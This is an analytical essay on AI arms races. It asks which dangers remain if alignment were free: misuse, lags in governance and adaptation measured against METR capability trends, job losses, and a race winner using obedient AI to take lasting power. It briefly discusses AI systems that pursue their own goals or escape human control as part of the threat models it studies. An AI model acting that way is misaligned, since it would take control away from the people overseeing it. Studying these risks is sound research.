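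Bostrom thinks that failing to solve these problems might be catastrophic. Suppose that mature biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, but prohibitively expensive to protect against one. If there are many independent powers, he expects that someone would eventually release it, perhaps by accident or in a blackmail attempt. Competing owners might also copy digital workers until each one earned only enough to cover its running costs, even if the workers suffered. A country that passed laws to protect them could lose business to other countries.

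Bostrom tentatively judges that, on balance, the political effects of close competition raise existential risk. If alignment is free, these effects are most of what remains of his case against close competition. One of his concerns about burdensome precautions also partly remains. He mentions ethical constraints that might rule out some useful kinds of computation, and a developer that respected them could still lose to one that didn't, even if both had obedient systems.

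According to Tomasik, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also argues that races harm safety because competing teams can't share what they learn about controlling AI. Tomasik replies that they wouldn't share what they learn about making AI more capable either, so secrecy also slows the race and the net effect is unclear. If alignment is free, teams lose nothing by keeping control methods to themselves, and only the slowing effect remains.

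Shulman and Armstrong, like Bostrom, see concentrated power as a possible remedy for misalignment. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that if early AI systems gave some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those countries might use them to enforce safety rules and slow later steps. Bostrom suggests that a developer with a large lead might have time to bring about global coordination against efficient but less desirable forms of AI. If alignment is free, nobody needs a dominant power to enforce precautions against misalignment, so the case for concentrated power is weaker than these authors thought.

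Tomasik doesn't rank botched AI against totalitarian AI, but his advice to donors hints at his priorities. He suspected that direct research like MIRI's had a higher expected value than promoting international cooperation, though he thought cooperation could be a valuable cause for donors who didn't want to fund MIRI. A friend had also warned him that discussing arms races might make governments start one sooner. One drawback he saw in an earlier race was that it would leave less time for work on friendly AI, meaning AI whose motives are reliably benevolent. This is only indirect evidence, because a donation can do more good against the smaller of two dangers if that danger is more neglected or easier to reduce.

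### What the formal models represented

The formal models narrowed the worry further. Armstrong and colleagues don't specify what their "AI-related disaster" is, but they introduce it with a reference to projects that aim to give AI "human-compatible values", so misalignment is the motive for the model. The mathematics doesn't depend on misalignment, however, and they suggest applying the model to races for other technologies.

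The model includes the harm of losing to a rival, but only as a reason for racing. Its graphs show only the probability of disaster, so if a team's worst enemy wins with a perfectly safe AI, that counts as a race without danger.

The authors feared more than accidents. Shulman and Armstrong had written about totalitarianism two years earlier, and four years later Bostrom called the control problem and the political problem the two "paramount problems" of extremely advanced AI. They probably modelled accidents rather than tyranny partly because accidents are easier to model. A single safety level can represent a team's precautions, whereas a model of tyranny would have to represent what the winner did with its victory and how everyone else responded.

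### Races for military AI

In some of the early literature on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong worried about AI that would greatly accelerate the development of new capabilities, and explicitly set aside the direct use of AI in warfare. They argued that drones did not greatly disturb the balance between leading military powers, because a state that was slightly behind could still defend itself or deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

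Writers on military AI were more concerned with the weapons themselves. *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* (2019) presents military AI as a growing source of instability and great-power competition. It argues that AI by itself had few strategic effects at that stage but could strengthen other technologies, including cyberweapons, robots and guided missiles. Bostrom's paper on openness cites a 2015 publication from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for similar concerns that autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI might start new arms races, make countries more willing to go to war, or give terrorists and assassins new tools. All of these harms could come from weapons that work as intended.

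Bostrom mentions these dangers but doesn't give them much weight. He also mentions that AI could help oppressive regimes find political dissidents. But he thinks favourable effects are perhaps at least as plausible, since automated weapons might reduce collateral damage and better surveillance might suppress crime and terrorism. He concludes that faster progress in AI would probably be beneficial in the short and medium term. Counting how often he mentions each danger would therefore overstate how much the military ones worried him.

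Military writers could also put safety first. A 2019 commentary in Foreign Affairs warns mainly that countries that believe they are in a race will rush to deploy unsafe AI systems, endangering themselves as much as their opponents. It dismisses the fear of a robot uprising and says the real threat will come from humans. Still, its concern is a much nearer-term version of the trade-off between speed and safety that worried people who wrote about superintelligence.

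Tomasik thought that AGI might well emerge first in robots, because they need clear goals and the ability to act effectively, and he considered military robotics one of the most likely causes of a robot arms race. He quoted Mark Gubrud, a critic of autonomous weapons, who feared a confrontation between robotic armies whose AI systems were too complex for anyone to understand. Free alignment would make such armies obey the governments in charge of them without making those governments less hostile.

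The connection has since become common. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) comes from an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI at a centre that studies how technologies with both civilian and military uses change global competition and security threats.

### Was "safety" the same as alignment?

Treating every concern about safety as a concern about misalignment would exaggerate the importance of misalignment. For example, Armstrong and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* on the dangers of AI. In a draft of this chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argues that few people would knowingly cause a global catastrophe, and he worries more about people who press a button in the confident but mistaken belief that it does something else. This focus on mistakes rather than malice helps explain why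 misuse gets less attention in later work.

Yudkowsky describes two ways an attempt to build friendly AI could fail. One is technical failure, in which the system doesn't work as its programmers expected. He illustrates this with a well-known story that, he warns, may not be true. Researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on photographs of forests, some with camouflaged tanks and some without. It classified a further set of their photographs perfectly but was useless to the Pentagon. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Free alignment would remove this failure, because the network was not detecting what its operators wanted it to detect.

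In a philosophical failure, the programmers build what they intended, but their goal was wrong. Yudkowsky imagines people who program an AI to introduce communism, or another political system they favour, because they sincerely believe it will make everyone happier. If they are wrong, the AI does great harm by doing what they intended. He thinks better technical understanding would help prevent this, because the programmers would give the AI the goal of improving people's lives and let it revise its beliefs about how to do so. He therefore regards the boundary between the two kinds of failure as vague. But if the programmers insisted on communism, a perfectly obedient AI would still carry out their mistake.

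Yudkowsky and colleagues give a similar example in their 2010 paper. An AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800, they write, might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggest instead an AI that does what people would have told it to do if they knew more and could consider more moral arguments. This is far more than the obedience that free alignment provides, so part of what they meant by the danger of unfriendly AI remains when alignment is free.

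Other authors use "safety" more loosely. When Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn of corner-cutting on safety, they could mean ordinary unreliability as well as misalignment. "Unsafe" in the Foreign Affairs commentary could also cover both. Even if alignment were free, a country might hurry a targeting system into service without testing it in fog, and the system may then kill the wrong people even though its goal is to find the right targets.

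These ambiguities matter less for the two texts that compare the dangers most explicitly, both of which give misalignment the greatest weight. Bostrom defines the control problem in nearly the same terms as alignment, and the accidents Shulman and Armstrong fear come from systems that pursue their own goals.

### A small circle of authors

The choice of texts may matter more than the definition of safety, because the eight texts in the table are far from independent. Shulman wrote or co-wrote four of them, and five have Shulman, Armstrong or Bostrom as an author. Tomasik relies on the 2013 model and on Shulman's earlier work, Bostrom thanks Shulman for help with several parts of his paper, and Armstrong and colleagues thank Ó hÉigeartaigh for discussions.

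Their institutions also had an influence. The Singularity Institute existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, mainly by promoting friendly AI. Researchers who already regarded misalignment as the central problem would naturally ask how a race might affect it. This doesn't make their reasons any worse, but their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent judgements would be.

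Apart from the five texts by Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom, there are only three: Tomasik's, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's, and the LessWrong entry. All three raise concerns about both safety and harms that free alignment wouldn't prevent, and none gives a reason for putting misalignment first. The case for ranking misalignment above the other harms of racing therefore comes almost entirely from one small group, though the wider concern that races are dangerous for several reasons at once is also found outside it.

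Some people outside this group ranked the dangers differently. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They considered whether the American military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, since doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first. As Chalmers explains the reasoning, advanced AI was risky for the United States, but Chinese AI would be far riskier. Free alignment would give people who thought this way even more to fear, because they could be sure that a Chinese system would do what China wanted.

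## How does racing shorten the time to govern and adapt?

Shulman worried in 2009 that machines designing their own successors would leave people no time to deliberate. This worry applies even if the machines obey people, who would still have to notice what the new systems were doing to society, agree on a response and carry it out. These steps take months or years, and AI keeps improving in the meantime.

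If a measure of AI capability doubles every d months and a law takes L months, then by the time the law is in force the measure has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d).

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It first estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The table applies both figures to responses that take different amounts of time. The last response listed is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024.

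| Response | Months | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rule | 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Fast law | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Ordinary law | 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
| EU AI Act | 39 | 48 times | 860 times |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four has the same effect as making every law take 75% longer. If a law takes 24 months, as much progress happens in that time as used to happen in 42 months.

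This matters most if AI becomes able to cause some serious harm before a law is in place. Suppose legislators start work when AI can complete one-hour tasks, and the harm becomes possible when it can complete 40-hour tasks. That takes 5.3 doublings, which is about 37 months at the slower rate and 21 months at the faster one. A law that takes 24 months would be in place more than a year before the harm becomes possible at the slower rate, but about three months after at the faster one.

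### What METR measures

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons based on over a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It doesn't measure how long the AI itself works.

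Equal multiples on this scale don't represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 64-fold increase in task length doesn't mean AI is 64 times as capable or as dangerous.

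The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and leaves out those who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different ways of handling this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, and that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The systematic error wouldn't affect the growth factor, which depends only on the doubling time. But a 10% error in a four-month doubling time would change the growth over 24 months from 64 times to anywhere between 44 and 102 times.

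A more serious doubt is whether the trend describes real work. A computer can check the results of METR's tasks, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. For its November 2026 update, METR added longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that in one new task, models designed evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes inside those companies are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. The length of the tasks OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those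 forecasts predicted.

The factor of 64 therefore applies to well-defined software tasks. By these accounts, AI is improving more slowly at work that requires judgement, so lawmakers have longer to regulate its use there. They have less time to regulate automated hacking, which is much closer to what METR tests.

### Racing is only one cause

Racing can shorten the doubling time if developers spend more or devote more of their staff and computers to capabilities. But progress can also speed up for other reasons. After examining Anthropic's internal data for nearly three months, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80%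 of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI use accounts for 80% of the increase, all other causes together would have made it only 1.2 times as fast. Even if racing were the only other cause, it would effectively lengthen a 24-month law by less than five months. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, which counts against the idea that rivals sped up by buying chips at an ever faster rate.

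These figures could understate the effect of racing. Fear of a rival might have led Anthropic to use AI in its research sooner or more widely, in which case racing also caused part of the 80%. The estimate covers only the change in pace, so any speedup from competition before October 2025 is already in the baseline. The share due to racing is unknown, and METR is very unsure about the 80%. Its measure may also exaggerate the acceleration, because it uses tasks that are easy to check.

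### What needs time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. Society can discourage a harmful use, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. To counter AI election manipulation, for example, governments can make it a crime, platforms can label the origin of videos, and courts can order a new vote if the manipulation succeeds anyway.

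To govern AI or adapt to it, someone has to identify the risk, find a suitable response, put it into practice and check whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking even after its dangers were widely understood. Smoking was a relatively simple case. AI often contributes to harm indirectly, so establishing that it is responsible may take longer.

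Even after people agree on the cause, government agencies need staff and money to respond, and some responses need several countries to cooperate. Bernardi and colleagues report that the UK's AI Safety Institute had not received access to leading models before their release, partly because coordinating with similar institutes elsewhere was difficult. They also note that delay can make a problem harder to solve. Mass unemployment might destabilise a society in a way that the first job losses would not, so a programme that would have worked early may be inadequate later.

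Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that many dangers require political agreements, new laws or changes in culture, and that these processes "cannot be sped up arbitrarily". Better machine learning doesn't by itself lead to an agreement between the United States and China that would prevent a war. They are answering a common argument for racing, which is that slowing AI down gains little because researchers need advanced models to learn how to align them. Their point about slow social responses still holds when alignment is free, although the argument it answers no longer applies, because nobody then needs advanced models for alignment research.

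Building defences takes time as well, since people must repair vulnerable software and prepare hospitals before someone misuses a new capability.

### Can obedient AI speed up the response?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI can help people deliberate. Free alignment makes this help more valuable, because a government could trust its AI advisers to do what it asked. If AI shortened the time each law takes by the same proportion as it shortened the doubling time, L/d would stay the same and the lag would cause no additional problem.

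In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) doubt that institutions could keep up with the technological progress AI would bring. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of progress in less than ten years. They argue that research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year, but the total cognitive work done by AI is growing hundreds of times faster than that done by humans. Once AI does about as much cognitive work as humans, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now.

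MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. The faster pace matters because people can't think ten times as fast. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the position of people in the sped-up century to living through the original one while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

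Formal schedules also slow governments down. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason for the delay was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A government could abolish the rule, but outsiders would then have less time to prepare objections.

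How much AI advisers help depends on how much of the process they can shorten. Suppose a law takes 12 months of research and drafting, then 12 months of consultation and debate. If AI cuts the first part to one month but can't shorten the second, the law still takes 13 months instead of 24.

| Doubling time | Growth during the original 24 months | Growth during the shortened 13 months |
|---|---|---|
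| 7 months | 11 times | 3.6 times |
| 4 months | 64 times | 9.5 times |
| 2 months | 4,096 times | 91 times |

At a four-month doubling time, the AI advisers more than offset the acceleration from the earlier seven-month trend. At two months they no longer do, and even if drafting were instant, the 12 months of debate would still allow a 64-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore becomes stronger as progress accelerates, because the part of lawmaking that AI can't shorten makes up more and more of the lag, but it doesn't show that the present pace is too fast for well-advised governments.

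They don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress. They also think aligned superintelligence could solve some of the resulting problems, but not those that arise before it exists or those whose best solution is available only beforehand. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will have it.

### When disruptions accumulate

Each harm discussed so far has its own law, but an accumulative catastrophe, in which successive disruptions weaken a society until it collapses, has many causes at once. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) names disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses among the possible causes.

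Kasirzadeh's definition doesn't require the disruptions to come quickly, but a society that could survive them if they came slowly could collapse if they came faster. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and collapses at 50. Each disruption removes 10 points, and the society can restore 5 points a year. With one disruption every two years, repairs keep up and the society survives indefinitely. With one disruption a year, it collapses after ten years, and with two a year, it collapses after a little over three.

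The example assumes that the rate of repair is fixed and that disruptions only do damage. A society might instead learn from each disruption and recover faster from the next. Kasirzadeh describes a possible route to catastrophe but doesn't measure how close any society is to collapse, so we can't use the hypothesis to estimate how much slower AI progress would have to be to avoid collapse.

### Is it better to adopt AI slowly?

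*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly a society should adopt a technology whose harms are still unknown. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. A sector should therefore adopt the technology only when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster.

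In their example, the initial probability that the technology is disastrous is 20%. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology can't abandon it, and the annual damage in each of those sectors is one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Putting these values into their formula gives the following results:

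| Years without a disaster | Remaining probability of disaster | Sectors that should have adopted (2.6% growth) | Sectors that should have adopted (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

In the model, the faster-improving technology should soon be adopted more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its power. Also, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, waiting a few more years sacrifices only a small share of them. The model therefore implies that if racing makes AI improve faster, AI should be adopted more slowly. Firms are likely to adopt it too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster.

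The long delays depend on how much danger is assumed. Acemoglu and Lensman start from a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk, and they double it to include lesser harms. Some of that risk presumably comes from misalignment, so free alignment would reduce it. If the initial risk were 10% instead of 20%, full adoption of the slower technology would take about 32 years instead of 43. The case for gradual adoption would be weaker but would remain.

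The result about faster technologies also requires damages to be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, as the later abstract of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* states. The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He argues that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if people can stop using the technology when it proves harmful.

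The disagreement is partly about which harms people have in mind. A school that adopts an AI tutor may find within a year that pupils are learning less, and can then withdraw the tutor. It would have learned very little by waiting. Learning from experience is much more dangerous with automated weapons, because a mistake could start a war.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass, but can't reverse an expansion. The firm also cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. They show that a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on expansion that the regulator updates as evidence arrives. If the firm chooses to go slower than the cap, it is waiting for information that might persuade it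 to stop, and this caution also benefits society.

Except in a short extension, the model leaves out the time that a speed limit gives people to build institutions or develop remedies. Including that time gives another reason to wait, particularly if harms are harder to remedy once the technology is in wide use. A bigger limitation for AI races is that the model has one firm and one regulator. It describes a good rule, but in a race the difficulty is getting anyone to adopt one, because a government can't impose a speed limit on a foreign rival, and its own firms will object that the limit helps the rival.

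### Would slower progress help workers?

Workers who lose their jobs to automation need time to find others. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, model workers whose jobs a new technology can do at ever lower cost. Using evidence on routine jobs in the United States, such as data entry, they estimate that only 2.7% of affected workers moved to other kinds of work each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in the same kind of job after ten years, and half after about 26.

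Lehr and Restrepo estimate that these workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and didn't recover until 2025. They calculate that the best policy would have taxed automation at 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, then gradually lowered the tax to 1% by 2020 at the earliest. Automation made these workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lifetimes, and the tax would have removed this loss.

Yet they find no overall gain from slowing the technology's improvement, even without a tax. Slower progress also protects workers' wages for a while, but it reduces what the economy can produce. A small tax reduces output very little, and the government can give the revenue to households. If AI resembles earlier automation, job losses are therefore a reason to tax its use during the transition but a poor reason to slow its development.

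AI might not resemble earlier automation. In the model, displaced workers move to jobs that the technology can't do, where wages are rising. If AI improved quickly enough to take over those jobs too, workers might have to move repeatedly or have nowhere to go. The estimates for routine jobs don't measure the value of slower progress in that case. A race could also prevent the tax that Lehr and Restrepo recommend, because a government that wants its companies to stay ahead will hesitate to tax what they sell.

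### The race as an argument against rules

Racing can delay society's response to AI as well as speed up the technology. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has opposed some rules, such as those on the use of copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt the country's chances in a race against China. The view they criticise, as they define it, gives states a reason to avoid any rule that might slow their own developers.

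The argument has some force when a rule causes a long delay and applies only to one side. If a rule delayed American developers by a year and Chinese developers not at all, the United States would lose a year of its lead. But many useful rules would cause far less delay. Reporting serious incidents, for example, takes some staff time but barely delays a company's next model. If a government accepted the argument against every rule, however short the delay, it would have no way to respond to AI until the race was over.

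If alignment were free, the argument against delay would be more persuasive politically. A legislator could no longer defend a delay by saying that the technology might escape human control, and would have to point to harms that are slower or harder to picture.

Competition also slows learning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that developers in a race keep their work secret so that rivals can't copy it, which deprives the public of information it needs to deliberate. For example, when METR examined Anthropic, the company had the right to remove confidential information from the report. Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said the information might speed up other AI developers. A government reading the report therefore has to rely largely on METR's judgement about how fast AI is improving.

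### Does slow diffusion leave enough time?

One reply is that AI capabilities affect society only when people use them, and that organisations change slowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes this view as treating AI as a "normal" technology that, like steam or electricity, spreads unevenly as institutions adjust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are its best-known defenders. On this view, a 64-fold increase in what AI can do in a laboratory might only slightly change what it does in offices and hospitals, and governments would have years to respond.

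Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by the models' weakness at open-ended tasks in METR's update. That weakness and Naam's data support the view that progress on tests overstates progress at work. If organisations need many years to reorganise around AI, the lag calculation is a poor guide to job losses, because those depend on how fast AI use grows.

Even slow diffusion can be too fast for some people to adapt to. Routine work in the United States disappeared over decades, yet Lehr and Restrepo find that the affected workers took a generation to recover.

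Other harms don't require AI to be widely used. One criminal group with a capable system could attack a power grid while most companies were still deciding whether to buy AI. The cost of building a system can also fall within the time it takes to pass a law. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

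AI developers are also among the fastest adopters of their own systems. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR credits AI use with most of the company's acceleration. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI does not slow the developers down. By the time it finishes, the available systems may be very different from the ones its regulators studied.

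## Could the winner of a race use obedient AI to take lasting power?

If AI developers set off an intelligence explosion by using their own systems for research, the first developer to do so might leave everyone else far behind. The people in charge of its obedient systems might use that lead to dominate other states or to take power within their own. They would need an enormous technological lead to dominate a nuclear power, but to take over their own state from inside they might need only control of the systems that do its work.

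### How a short lead could grow

Shulman and Armstrong imagine a state that gains a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI and uses it to start an intelligence explosion. Its rivals might be only months behind, but they would be many technological generations behind until their own intelligence explosions began. Shulman and Armstrong think the leader is much more likely to be able to safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival if it is many generations ahead than if it is one generation ahead.

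They give no figures, but a simple example shows how the gap could open. Suppose two states' AI improves at the same ordinary rate, with one state three months ahead. The leader's systems then make its research 20 times faster. Over the next three months, the leader makes 60 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes three. Because the rival started three months behind, it is now 60 months, or five years, behind. If the rival's own explosion then begins and is just as fast, the gap stops growing but doesn't close.

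In general, the gap is the lead by the calendar multiplied by the speed-up:

| Lead by the calendar | Research twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 3 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 7 months | 14 months | 5.8 years | 11.7 years |

Many AI experts consider speed-ups of this size plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of participants thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are opinions about something nobody has observed, and they concern the world's progress rather than a single developer's.

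Shulman and Armstrong cite nuclear weapons as evidence that one state can stay years ahead of another in a race. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it, so the early gaps would probably have been longer without this help. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and didn't use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Shulman and Armstrong expect that after an intelligence explosion, keeping a monopoly would take far fewer resources and lives, which would remove one reason for restraint. The history is still better evidence that a state can have a long lead than that it would exploit one.

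### What the argument assumes

The arithmetic gives only the size of the gap in research. For this gap to become lasting dominance, all of the following must be true:

1. AI can do nearly all the work of research, including experiments.
2. The rival doesn't catch up by copying or stealing the leader's systems.
3. Research keeps producing useful results. If it soon runs out of them, the rival reaches the same limit three months later.
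4. The leader can turn its research into working weapons and defences before the rival responds.
5. These weapons and defences can defeat a nuclear deterrent.
6. Nobody stops the leader first, for example by attacking its data centres.
7. The leader is willing to use its advantage, and uses it to keep rivals from ever catching up.

All of these are still necessary when alignment is free. Free alignment helps with the first, because the leader can let its systems work without checking that they are loyal, but the physical limits on experiments remain. If 95% of research work runs 20 times faster and nothing can speed up the other 5%, research overall is only about ten times faster. If that share is 20% instead, research is about four times faster, and a three-month lead is worth about a year of research at the original speed.

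The assumption that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence is probably the most demanding. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it stopped rivals from credibly threatening nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could thwart these methods and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome.

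A simple calculation supports Fearon. If a rival has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one, an average of three would survive, and the chance that none would is about 5%. Raising the 99% to 99.9% increases that chance to only about 74%. These figures are invented, and they assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. An attack that disabled the rival's whole command network would do much better, while a single flaw in the leader's plan could let many warheads survive. Few governments would risk several cities on a plan tested only in simulations, even if the AI that designed it was completely obedient.

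### Would gradual progress prevent dominance?

Another condition, according to Katzke and Futerman, is that military capability must improve in a very fast or sudden leap. If progress were gradual, they argue, other states could run their own projects and keep up. States that were losing would also realize it early enough to steal the leader's work or interfere with it, and the benefits of gradual progress would tend to spread across borders.

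Gradual progress doesn't by itself keep the gap small. Suppose the leader's research speed doubles every six months, and the rival follows the same path three months later. After a year, the leader is working four times as fast as at the start, and the rival is about ten months of ordinary progress behind. After 26 months, the leader reaches a twentyfold speed-up, and the gap is more than four years, nearly as large as the gap from a sudden explosion. But the rival has had two years to notice and respond, so the strength of Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on how effective that response is.

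Theft is the response that takes the fewest resources. Katzke and Futerman think states may be able to steal a model's trained parameters despite strict security, because employees make mistakes, take bribes, give in to extortion or act on their convictions. When alignment is free, a stolen model is more valuable because the thief can retrain it to obey them.

But a thief also needs computers to run the stolen model. If the rival has a quarter of the leader's computing power, and research speed is proportional to computing power, the model gives it a fivefold speed-up against the leader's twentyfold one. The theft closes the gap, which then grows by 15 months of progress every month and is back to five years after four months. A rival that stole the newest model every month would never be more than 15 months behind. Espionage can therefore keep a rival in the race if it succeeds repeatedly,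 but the leader may be using its AI to look for spies.

### From research to military power

Even a revolutionary technology tends to change armed forces slowly. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) examines the military effects of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on changes in other technologies. Engineers had the electric dynamo by 1866 and the transformer by 1886, but electrical equipment took decades to spread through armies and navies, which used it for communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons. Electricity also made factories more productive, so countries could make more weapons. Ding and Dafoe expect similar delays with AI.

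These delays make a sudden victory less likely, but they don't guarantee that rivals will catch up. Ding and Dafoe argue that an army can't make full use of a commercial technology such as AI without skilled people, firms and infrastructure in the civilian economy. They disagree with scholars who expect such technologies to spread quickly to militaries everywhere and narrow the gaps between them. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia's electrical industry was weak and Britain gained far more from electrification. Russia kept pace with Britain in adopting submarines, a narrower technology, so its general backwardness can't explain the whole difference.

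If AI follows the same pattern as electricity, the first state to build AGI won't dominate the world within months. A state with a strong AI industry might pull steadily ahead over decades, regardless of who built the best model first. That would be a serious shift in power, but other states would have time to form alliances and build their own industries.

An intelligence explosion might shorten the delays, because they come partly from a lack of skills and complementary inventions, and AI could supply both. Factories are harder to speed up. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Suppose each side needs two years to build a missile defence after its AI has designed one. A leader that is three months ahead by the calendar finishes three months before its rival, even if its research was five years' worth of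 progress ahead. To gain lasting power, it has to use those three months to stop the rival from finishing. It has more time only if its research has also made its factories much faster, for example by filling them with robots that build more robots.

### Does close competition disperse power?

So far, no AI model has stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines measures of language models' abilities into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. When Epoch AI published this comparison in July 2026, the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024, and a typical leading model had stayed first for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

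In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong concludes that the market is no longer "winner-take-all" if the ECI is the right measure and the best model's edge has really shrunk from 26% to 6%. This is plausible for profits, since customers can switch to a model that is nearly as good. Political power is different because a government with authority over the three best developers loses nothing when they overtake one another.

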